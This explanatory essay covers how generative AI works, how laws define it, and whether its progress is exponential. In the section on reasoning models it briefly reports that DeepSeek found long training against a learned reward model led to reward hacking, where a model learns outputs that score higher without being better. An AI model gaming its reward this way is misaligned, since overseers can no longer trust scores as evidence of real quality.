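# Generative AI: What Sets It Apart from Other AI, and Whether Its Progress Is Exponential

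## How generative AI works and how it differs from other AI

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) learns the patterns in a body of data well enough to produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and image generators such as Midjourney. Most of the AI that people encountered before about 2022 did narrower tasks, such as sorting spam, scoring loan applicants or choosing chess moves. Statutes and textbooks draw the line between generative and other AI in slightly different places, but the main technical difference is old and fairly simple. Generative AI has also improved quickly, and people often call its progress exponential. Judging that claim requires some understanding of what these systems compute and how people measure their performance.

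A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an email, and returns an output, such as the probability that the email is spam. Training sets the parameters using examples. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Over many repetitions, the errors shrink. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where programmers write the instructions by hand. It also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Improvements that users notice can come from the model or from the rest of the system.

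### Predicting labels and modelling data

Let x stand for an input and y for a label. A discriminative model learns P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative model learns the distribution of the data themselves, which is P(x), or P(x, y) if the data come with labels. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, still uses this distinction to sort them. Learning P(x) makes it possible to sample, which means drawing new examples at random, each with the probability that the model assigns to it. P(y|x) can't be used to generate new inputs this way because it requires an x to start from.

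A tiny case makes this concrete. Take three sentences as the entire training data: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "a cat slept". Count which words follow which, and turn the counts into probabilities:

| Current word | Next word, with its probability |
| --- | --- |
| (start of sentence) | the 2/3, a 1/3 |
| the | cat 1 |
| a | cat 1 |
| cat | sat 1/3, ran 1/3, slept 1/3 |
| sat, ran or slept | (end of sentence) 1 |

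Generating a sentence means starting at the top row, drawing a word at random with the stated odds, then going to that word's row and drawing again. One possible result is "a cat sat", which appears nowhere in the training data. Its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 (the step from "a" to "cat" is certain). The table can produce six sentences, three of them new, and the new ones together make up 4/9 of its output.

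All of that novelty arises because the table looks up only the last word. If it looked up the last two, "a cat" would always lead to "slept", and the table could only repeat the three training sentences. A two-word table built from more text gives stranger results. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), prints a sentence sampled from such a table of Jane Austen's prose. The sentence, which includes the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed", is plausible English over each short stretch but meaningless as a whole.

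A classifier trained on the same three sentences also needs labels, such as "moving" for "the cat ran" and "resting" for the other two. The simplest rule that fits is to answer "moving" whenever "ran" appears. "Cat" appears in every sentence, so it doesn't help predict the label. This rule correctly labels the unseen sentence "a cat ran", but it also labels "ran the the" as "moving" because it contains no information about which strings of words are likely. The classifier doesn't need that information to label sentences, and leaving it out makes the classifier much smaller, but it can't write sentences without it.

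A generative model, on the other hand, can classify. Bayes' rule converts one kind of probability into the other:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x)

Suppose we can see only the first word of a sentence, "the". One of the three training sentences is about moving, so P(moving) = 1/3. That sentence begins with "the", so P(the|moving) = 1. Two of the three sentences begin with "the", so P(the) = 2/3. The rule gives 1 × 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2. Counting directly gives the same answer, because one of the two sentences that begin with "the" is about moving.

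The prevailing view in statistics around 2000 was that this detour was not worth taking. The theorist Vladimir Vapnik had advised that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". In 2001 Ng and Jordan tested that view in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* by comparing a matched pair of methods. Naive Bayes, which is generative, applies Bayes' rule while treating the features of the input (the words of an email, say) as independent of one another within each class. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, adds up weighted features and converts the sum directly into P(y|x). They showed that logistic regression does at least as well with unlimited data, but that naive Bayes can approach its own error limit with far fewer examples. Under suitable conditions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features,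 while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the features therefore doubles the examples needed for logistic regression but adds only a fixed number for naive Bayes. On 15 public datasets, naive Bayes tended to do better when examples were scarce, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as they accumulated.

The trade-off has held up only in part. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with modern neural networks, training each from scratch on nine text datasets. In their largest networks, which had 12 layers, the generative classifiers performed best when labelled data were scarce, as the older result suggests. This pattern did not appear in one-layer networks, where only the discriminative model improved with more data. When data were plentiful, the best 12-layer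 model was one that learns to fill in masked words, which the researchers call "pseudo-generative" because it does not model P(x|y) explicitly.

Training data explains why generative models came to dominate the field better than the contest above does, since that contest was about labelling. Somebody has to label each example a classifier trains on, whereas a model of P(x) can learn from unlabelled examples, and the internet holds an enormous supply of them.

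### How a large language model writes

A language model does what the cat table does, but with a neural network in place of the table. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the textbook, show a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. A real table would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table keyed to the last ten would need 10⁵⁰ rows, nearly all of them empty because nobody has ever written those ten tokens in a row. A neural network computes each row only when it is needed, by passing the input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Similar contexts produce similar internal numbers, so the network can give sensible probabilities even after a new passage. The "large" in "large language model" refers to the number of parameters and the amount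 of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂|x₁) × … × P(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right looks like the output of a classifier whose labels are the entire vocabulary. The product of these factors is P(x), which is why a model that predicts the next word counts as generative.

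When a user types a question, the following happens:

1. The software joins the question to any earlier conversation and to a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer.
2. It cuts this text into tokens and replaces each with an embedding, a list of (for example) 768 numbers that sits close to the lists for tokens of similar meaning.
3. The network processes the embeddings and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
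4. The software draws one token according to those probabilities.
5. It adds that token to the text and goes back to step 3, until the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text so far is "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" is drawn, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 in the next round, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw in step 4 is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so less likely words are drawn more often.

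Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in billions or trillions of tokens of real text from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The network acquires a good deal of knowledge this way. To assign a high probability to "Virginia Woolf" after a phrase about the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it has to encode in its parameters who wrote the book. Pretraining alone does not make the network an assistant, though. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. That is a reasonable continuation of text from the web, where one exercise often follows another.

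Developers fix this with two more stages of training. Instruction tuning continues the same next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked by a person or another model, and trains the model to shift probability from the worse response to the better one. After both stages, the most probable continuation of a question is usually a helpful answer.

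### How image generators work

Most image generators use diffusion, which works on the whole picture at once. Training starts by spoiling pictures. The software takes an image from the training set and mixes it with random noise, in the proportion

noisy image = a × image + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

and picks a different mixture each time, from nearly clean to almost pure static. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and usually a caption, and has to predict the noise. The penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that the software really added.

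To generate an image, the software starts from pure static and a user's caption. The network estimates the noise in the image, the software subtracts a fraction of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, often for a few dozen rounds. Early rounds fix only the broad layout, and later rounds settle edges and texture. The method works because the estimated noise points away from pictures common in the training data, so subtracting it moves the image towards pictures that are probable given the caption. Different starting static gives a different picture. The method can also be applied to text. Kasa and colleagues include a version in which the "noise" replaces words with blanks and the network learns to restore them.

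An older design, the generative adversarial network of 2014, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes a mixture of real and generated images and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors and the generator to cause more of them. When training goes well, which it often does not, the discriminator eventually does no better than chance. The design thus uses a discriminative model to train a generative one. It also stretches the textbook definition of a generative model a little, because it produces samples without computing P(x).

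### From predicting text to reasoning and acting

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a model to reason, argues that training a model to imitate people's worked solutions limits it to the level of those examples and prevents it from finding better methods that no person would use. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, the attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Scoring is the hard part, but in mathematics and programming a simple rule can do it, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases.

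DeepSeek's experiment went as follows. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule gave each attempt a reward r for a correct answer, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with its 15 siblings:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and attempts are scored only on correctness (1 or 0), the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, none beats the average and the question provides no training signal for correctness. Useful questions are therefore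 those the model solves only some of the time.

Although nobody showed the model how to reason, over 10,400 training steps, or roughly 5.3 million attempts, its responses grew longer and began to include checks, restarts and alternative approaches. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used here as a benchmark, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek corrected this in the released version with further training, which slightly reduced its performance. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and the intermediate text they write is called their chain of thought.

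This method depends on a reliable check. For open questions, where no rule can check the answer, DeepSeek used a second model trained on preferences to supply the reward. The company found that long training with such a reward could lead to reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to produce outputs that score higher without being better. This is one reason to expect the fastest gains where answers are easy to verify.

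An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps. The technical change is small. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as adding a set of actions to the tokens that the model can produce. When the model writes something like Search[Apple Remote], the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. In their example, the model has to find which other device can control the program that the Apple Remote was designed for. The first search shows that the program is called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails but returns a list of similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". The model searches for that title and finds the answer, which is the function keys of a keyboard.

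Checkable rewards suit agents well because the check can apply to the outcome of a whole run. An agent repairing a program, for example, may read files, edit them and run tests many times, and the reward depends on whether the program passes at the end. This training favours sequences of actions that recover from a failed step, and ordinary text rarely records such sequences in full.

### The contrast with other kinds of AI

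Rule-based programs can also hold a conversation of sorts. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and rearranging the words into a reply. Some people grew so attached that they asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. But every reply came from a template a programmer had written, so improving the program meant writing more templates. A language model improves when its developer trains it on more or better data, and no one writes its replies in advance.

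Classifiers and scoring models are trained too, but their developers fix the set of possible outputs beforehand. Many of these models are predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome or scores a case, for example by estimating the risk that a borrower will default. A recommender similarly estimates how likely a person is to watch each film in a catalogue and lists the most likely first, so it can only recommend films that already exist.

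Game-playing programs are closer to generative AI, since a chess or Go program produces a sequence of moves that may never have been played before. The classical method is search, in which the program looks ahead through legal moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions and picks the most promising move. Some of these programs also learn by reinforcement, with a win or a loss as the reward, much as reasoning models do. The big difference is in the space of choices. A language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step, while a Go board has only 361 points. The rules of Go also determine who has won, whereas most of what people ask of a language model has no rules that define success.

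These categories describe how a system is built better than they describe how it is used. Instruction-tuning data include many labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, which a language model does by writing the label as text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained on enough English Romantic poetry, which can recognise new poems in that style as well as produce them. One generative model can therefore replace a range of specialised classifiers, though a small classifier costs far less to run and remains the sensible choice for many routine jobs.

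### What this means for measuring progress

Researchers can easily score a classifier by running it on labelled examples it did not see in training and counting the proportion it gets right. The same procedure works for a language model on arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, but not for a translation, a summary or a piece of advice, because many different outputs would be good. Researchers used to count how many words a machine's translation shared with a human one, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that a superb translation might share none. The alternatives are to ask people for ratings, which is slow and expensive, or to ask another language model, which is cheap but introduces that model's own errors.

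Because the software chooses each token partly at random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. DeepSeek's 77.9% on AIME is an average over single attempts. When the company had the same model attempt each problem several times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. A benchmark score therefore depends on the test procedure as well as the model, including how many attempts the model gets, how long it may reason, and which tools it can use. Scores from different years may differ in all of these conditions.

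Measuring a language model's overall ability also requires choosing which tasks to count. A spam filter has one task, so its error rate is a fair summary of how good it is. A language model can attempt anything that people can put into text, and it may be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. The MMLU benchmark has 15,908 questions across 57 subjects, but they are all multiple-choice. They are also on the web, so they can end up in the training data and inflate the score. There is no complete list of possible tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so any single score for overall ability depends on which tasks someone chose and how they weighted them.

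## How laws and scholars define generative AI

Legislators define generative AI to settle which companies owe which duties, and they rarely mention probability distributions. A definition can depend on how a system was built (whether developers trained it to imitate data), what it produces (whether it outputs new text, images or other content) or how it is used (whether people use it to make content or for something else, such as deciding whom to hire). A chatbot that writes poems is generative by all three criteria. Many other systems meet some of the criteria but not others, and the official texts don't all use the same one.

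### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define generative AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised legislators in 2023, while they were still negotiating the text, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The rules for large generative models were therefore added to an earlier scheme that ranks AI systems by the risks of their uses.

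The Act's definition of an AI system, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions, covers machines that infer "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Under this definition a credit scorer generates predictions, so the word "generate" doesn't help much to distinguish generative AI from other AI. ChatGPT differs from a credit scorer by generating content.

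The Act covers large generative models under another category, general-purpose AI models, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 99, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls large generative models "a typical example" because they can generate content flexibly. The category does not require a particular training method, and Recital 97 mentions self-supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning only as typical approaches. A model qualifies by the range of tasks it can perform, so the test concerns its possible uses rather than its actual ones.

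Since generality is hard to measure, the European Commission also has a shortcut. According to its *General FAQ*, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This shortcut sometimes gives the wrong answer. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's counterexample, a model that meets both conditions but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The Austrian regulator RTR accordingly tells companies that general-purpose AI and generative AI are similar but not identical concepts.

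Article 50(2) comes closer to defining generative AI. It requires providers of any system "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark that content so that software can detect its artificial origin, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

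Applying this output test involves judgements about purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding on courts, start from the aim of protecting people from deception. They therefore exclude material that people never see and edits that don't change what the content means, such as correcting grammar or removing dust spots from a photograph. Summarising a text or removing a person from a photograph is not exempt. The Commission also counts colourising a black-and-white picture as a minor edit, even though the software has to invent colours that the original never recorded. Software can therefore be generative in how it works and still fall outside the marking duty.

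A newer ban depends on the circumstances as well as the output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the ban applies from 2 December 2026. A provider whose system was not meant to generate such images violates the ban only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider's safeguards are inadequate.

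### China, California and NIST

China's interim measures on generative AI services have the simplest wording. They define generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. The definition doesn't mention training. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover a bank's chatbot if it is open to customers but not if only the bank's staff can use it.

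Two California laws, AB 2013 and SB 942, define generative AI as AI that can produce "derived synthetic content" that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of its training data. This definition depends on both what a system produces and how it is built, and it is fairly close to the textbook idea of modelling the distribution of the data. ELIZA, the template-based therapist program of 1966, falls outside it because it had no training data, though it arguably meets the Chinese definition because it produced text. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. SB 942 requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a tool for detecting images, video and audio made by their systems. The tool doesn't have to detect text, even though the law's definition of generative AI includes it.

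The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, a guide to managing the technology's risks, in July 2024. NIST took its definition from an executive order by President Biden, which described generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content. California's definition uses almost the same wording. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile kept the same legal standing because companies had never had to follow it.

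| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Range of possible uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Applies since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to systems already on the market | Output |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 August 2023 | Output, limited to public services |
| California's AB 2013 and SB 942 | Start dates of 1 January and 2 August 2026 | Construction and output |
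| NIST's generative AI profile | Voluntary guidance | Construction and output |

### Generative and predictive AI

Outside the law, people more often contrast generative AI with predictive AI. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that arguments about AI often resemble those in an imaginary world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, but one side is thinking of bicycles and the other of trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider generative AI unreliable and often oversold, but also useful and quickly improving. They think predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast people's futures to make decisions about them, mostly does not work, and they doubt that it can.

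One reason is that a decision can change the outcome the model was trained to predict. For example, one model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. They died less often because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would have deprived these patients of the care that lowered their risk.

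Another reason is that lives may be inherently hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about each family to predict six outcomes for teenagers and their families, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts. If chance is the main obstacle, larger models won't help much. But the challenge doesn't quite establish that chance is the main obstacle, because the dataset covered only a few thousand families and a much larger one might have revealed more. The argument is also specific to people's lives and doesn't show that AI must be bad at other predictions, such as weather forecasts.

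The distinction between generative and predictive AI is useful, but one system can be both. "Generative" usually describes what a system produces, while "predictive" describes how someone uses the result.

### Bender's objection to "AI"

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the broader term "artificial intelligence". She traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, which used it to group diverse research problems and separate them from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. It now covers programs that calculate the shapes of proteins, choose moves in Go, translate, transcribe, recommend films, match photographs of faces and generate media. She argues that calling all of these AI suggests a single technology that can learn anything, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. General definitions of AI tend to rely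 on human intelligence, which she considers ill-defined too.

The history doesn't settle the matter, since a term coined to attract funding can still come to name something coherent. Bender's technical point is stronger. She accepts that one type of algorithm may suit many tasks, but says that each system trained on a specific task remains specialised for it. A protein model can't play Go, and progress in modelling proteins is no evidence of progress in Go. Her point is harder to apply to language models, because a modern one does many jobs with the same parameters, whether or not it learns as flexibly as a person.

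Either way, Bender is right that anyone discussing AI should give a working definition that suits the purpose. "AI is improving exponentially" can't be true or false until someone specifies which systems are improving. Her list has a separate entry for machines that generate synthetic media, so her argument leaves room for generative AI as a narrower category. Machine translation also has its own entry, although translation systems produce new text too.

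### Five hard cases

The table applies the three tests to five systems. The output column follows Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which has the most detailed official guidance.

| System | Construction | Output | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model that scores job applications | Generative | A score, outside the duty | Predictive |
| Protein-structure model | Depends on the version | Atomic coordinates, probably outside | Scientific estimation |
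| Machine translator | Mostly generative | Text, but exempt | Converting existing content |
| Go program | Not generative | A move, outside | Choosing actions |
| Coding agent | Generative | Code and actions, mostly outside | Carrying out tasks |

**Scoring job applications.** A company can give a language model a CV and ask for a score out of ten. The model is generative, but the European Commission excludes short sequences of numbers or letters from the marking duty. If the company also asks for a summary of each applicant, that summary would normally need to be marked. The Act's heavier duties depend on how the system is used. Employment is one of its high-risk areas, where providers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An older statistical model that did the same job would face the same requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus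 moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, so these duties don't apply yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts also apply here, because a better language model may read a CV more accurately, but the CV may still contain little information about how the applicant will perform.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and calculates its likely shape. Like a classifier, it predicts y from x, but here y is a set of atomic positions. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, starts with random atomic positions and removes the noise step by step, as an image generator does. Both produce much the same kind of file, but only AlphaFold 3 is clearly generative in how it is built. The European guidelines don't mention proteins, but they exempt point clouds and 3D meshes, which atomic coordinates resemble. Both models are also narrow. *European Commission publishes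 guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that weather models probably fall outside the general-purpose category for that reason, and a model that only predicts protein structures looks similar.

**Machine translation.** The statistical translators of the early 1990s used Bayes' rule. To translate from French, they looked for the English sentence with the highest value of

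P(English) × P(French|English)

which made them generative in the full textbook sense. Neural translators learn P(English|French) directly. This has the form of a discriminative model, but the "label" is a whole sentence, and the network usually writes it one token at a time, like any language model. By output, the case seems easy, because the English sentence did not exist before. But the European position changed within months. Commenting on the draft guidelines of May 2026, Conventus Law read Article 50(2) as covering single-purpose tools such as translation engines. The final version, published in July, lists AI translations among the minor alterations that need no mark. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* describes this as part of a significant expansion of the exclusions. The software was the same throughout, as was the wording of the duty. The Commission's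 reason is that a translation leaves the meaning of the text unchanged.

A typical Go program is not generative AI under any of the three tests. It relies on search, its output is a few characters naming a point on the board, and people use it to win games. A language model playing Go would count as generative by its construction, but not by its output or use.

Everything a coding agent does begins as generated text, but the European Commission excludes source code, and comments that form an integral part of it, from Article 50(2). Chains of thought, web requests and browser actions don't count as synthetic content either, though an email the agent writes to a person does. If an agent spends an hour reading files, editing a program and running tests, then reports to the user in two sentences, those two sentences may be the only part of its work that needs a mark. These exclusions make sense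 in a rule against deception, but a general definition of generative AI with the same exclusions would leave out most of what the agent is for. California's definition fits coding agents more naturally, since the code they write is text that resembles the code in their training data.

### Which systems the exponential claim is about

People who call the progress of generative AI exponential mostly mean frontier language models, the most capable ones at a given date, and the agents built on them. How these systems are built identifies them better than what they produce or how people use them. The same model may write an essay, answer a multiple-choice question and repair a program, and researchers have measured progress on all three. A definition limited to synthetic content would leave out code and agents' actions, which provide some of the strongest evidence of improvement.

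That evidence has little bearing on image generators. They share the name "generative" and some methods with language models, but a language model's ability to finish longer programming tasks doesn't show how fast generated images are improving. The evidence is even less relevant to predictive AI, such as the models lenders use to predict who will default, which don't become twice as accurate when a coding agent can work for twice as long.

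## What it means to call AI progress exponential

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Bacteria that divide once an hour do this, and so does money at a fixed rate of interest. In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means very fast, and some of the disagreement about AI comes from people switching between the two meanings.

### The mathematics of doubling

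The formula for exponential growth is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

where x₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time. When t equals T, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled. When t equals 2T, it has quadrupled. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A logarithmic axis places each value at a height proportional to its logarithm, so 10, 20, 40 and 80 are equally far apart. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on such an axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. It is easy to get this backwards and take the straight line for steady, modest gains. On an ordinary axis the same data turn sharply upwards.

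Suppose the best AI models can complete tasks that take a person 10 minutes, and that this task length doubles every 7 months. In two years it doubles about 3.43 times, which multiplies it by about 10.8, to 108 minutes. If it doubles every 3.6 months instead, it doubles about 6.67 times in two years and reaches about 17 hours. After four years, the slower trend gives about 19 hours and the faster one about 1,720 hours, or 43 weeks of full-time work.

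Both doubling times are realistic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives similar doubling times for that length, about 7 months over the long run and about 3.5 months more recently. Anyone who extrapolates has to choose between them, and the choice soon affects the forecast more than the starting point does.

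### Exponential growth can be slow

Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives a rule of thumb that something growing by x% per period takes about 72/x periods to double. A savings account that pays 2% a year therefore grows exponentially but needs about 36 years to double. Linear growth can be faster at first. Inference, a science review, compares a series that adds ten at each step (1, 11, 21 and so on) with one that doubles (1, 2, 4 and so on). The linear series is ahead for the first five steps, but after ten it has reached only 101, while the doubling series has reached 1,024.

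Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects to the looser use of "exponential" in an essay by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick used the word eight times. His evidence included five charts, a 15-second video and six pictures of otters on aeroplanes, generated by AI over three years. The pictures may have improved enormously, but unlike the charts, they have no numbers attached, so there is no growth factor to calculate.

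Even when progress is measured in numbers, a short record is weak evidence of exponential growth, because many curves can pass through the same few points. For example, each curve in the table starts at 10 minutes and reaches 20 minutes after 7 months.

| Growth | Formula | Minutes after 14 months | Minutes after 28 months | On a logarithmic axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | x₀ + a·t | 30 | 50 | Rises less and less steeply |
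| Power law, exponent 2 | c·(t + s)² | 33 | 71 | Rises less and less steeply |
| Logistic, ceiling of 80 | K / (1 + b·2^(−t/T)) | 35 | 65 | Almost straight early on, then levels off |
| Exponential | x₀ · 2^(t/T) | 40 | 160 | Straight |
| Hyperbolic | x₀ / (1 − t/d) | Infinite | None | Rises more and more steeply |

Linear growth adds the same amount, a, in each period. A power law raises time to a fixed power (s sets the starting time), so every doubling takes longer than the last. A logistic curve is S-shaped: it starts out almost exponential, is steepest at half its ceiling K, and then flattens. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Here the doublings take 7 months, then 3.5, then 1.75, and infinitely many fit into the 14 months before the date d. No real quantity can reach infinity, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before that date. Even so, talk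 of a technological "singularity" is usually based on this kind of growth.

After 14 months the logistic and exponential curves differ by only 5 minutes, which a modest measurement error could hide. By 28 months the logistic curve is at 65 minutes and the exponential curve is at 160.

### From Moore's law to a "Moore's law for intelligence"

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical computer chips had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to about two years. Moore's law in this form describes growth in the number of components, which doesn't measure how useful the resulting computers will be.

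The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much broader claim in his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to chips. He argued that each technology eventually reached its limits but another took over, so a chain of S-curves added up to continued exponential growth. He also thought that the rate of growth was itself growing, and that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Calculations per dollar can be measured, but nobody has defined a "year of progress", so it's hard to know what would show that Kurzweil was wrong.

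AI researchers found their own regularities around 2020 with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has connected these regularities with Moore's law. At a summit in India in February 2026, he compared AI progress to a "Moore's law for intelligence", according to The American Bazaar (2026).

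In one essay, Amodei describes "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood writes that this reinterprets scaling laws much as people have reinterpreted Moore's law "to ensure its survival". His warning is fair, because a trend can never fail if people can switch to a different quantity whenever growth in the old one slows.

### What the proponents say is growing

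Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the blog post "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" in September 2025. He compared doubts about AI to the complacency of the first weeks of Covid-19, when case numbers were small but doubling. He relied mainly on METR's task length, but also used GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert. Task length can in principle keep doubling, but a GDPval score is a percentage, so it can't double many times before it reaches 100%.

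Amodei has described AI progress using several quantities. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work. These levels can be ranked, but it isn't obvious that any of them is twice another. Amodei used "the end" to mean that AI was close to matching large numbers of brilliant experts, his "country of geniuses in a data center", not that progress was about to stall.

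In a more technical essay of June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". This claim is about growth with compute rather than time. Compute has grown roughly exponentially, so if capability were exponential in compute, it would grow far faster than exponentially over time. Amodei probably didn't intend anything so strong. In the interview with Patel, he described results on mathematics contests as "log-linear" in the length of training, which means that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. If each doubling adds 5 points and training doubles every six months, the score rises by 10 points a year, which is linear growth from an exponentially growing input.

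More recently, Amodei has used the claim to argue for caution. In September 2026, he called the "exponential" growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published that month, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically" fast since about the summer. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation.

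Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tends to be vaguer about which quantity is growing. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote of "the long arc of exponential technological progress" and "one smooth curve", without saying what the curve measures. He was more specific that November, when he said that AI had moved from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and that the cost of intelligence was falling about 40-fold a year, according to Business Today (2025). A price that falls at that rate halves about every ten weeks, which is exponential decline. This matters a great deal to customers because it makes existing abilities cheaper, but it doesn't by itself make the best models more capable.

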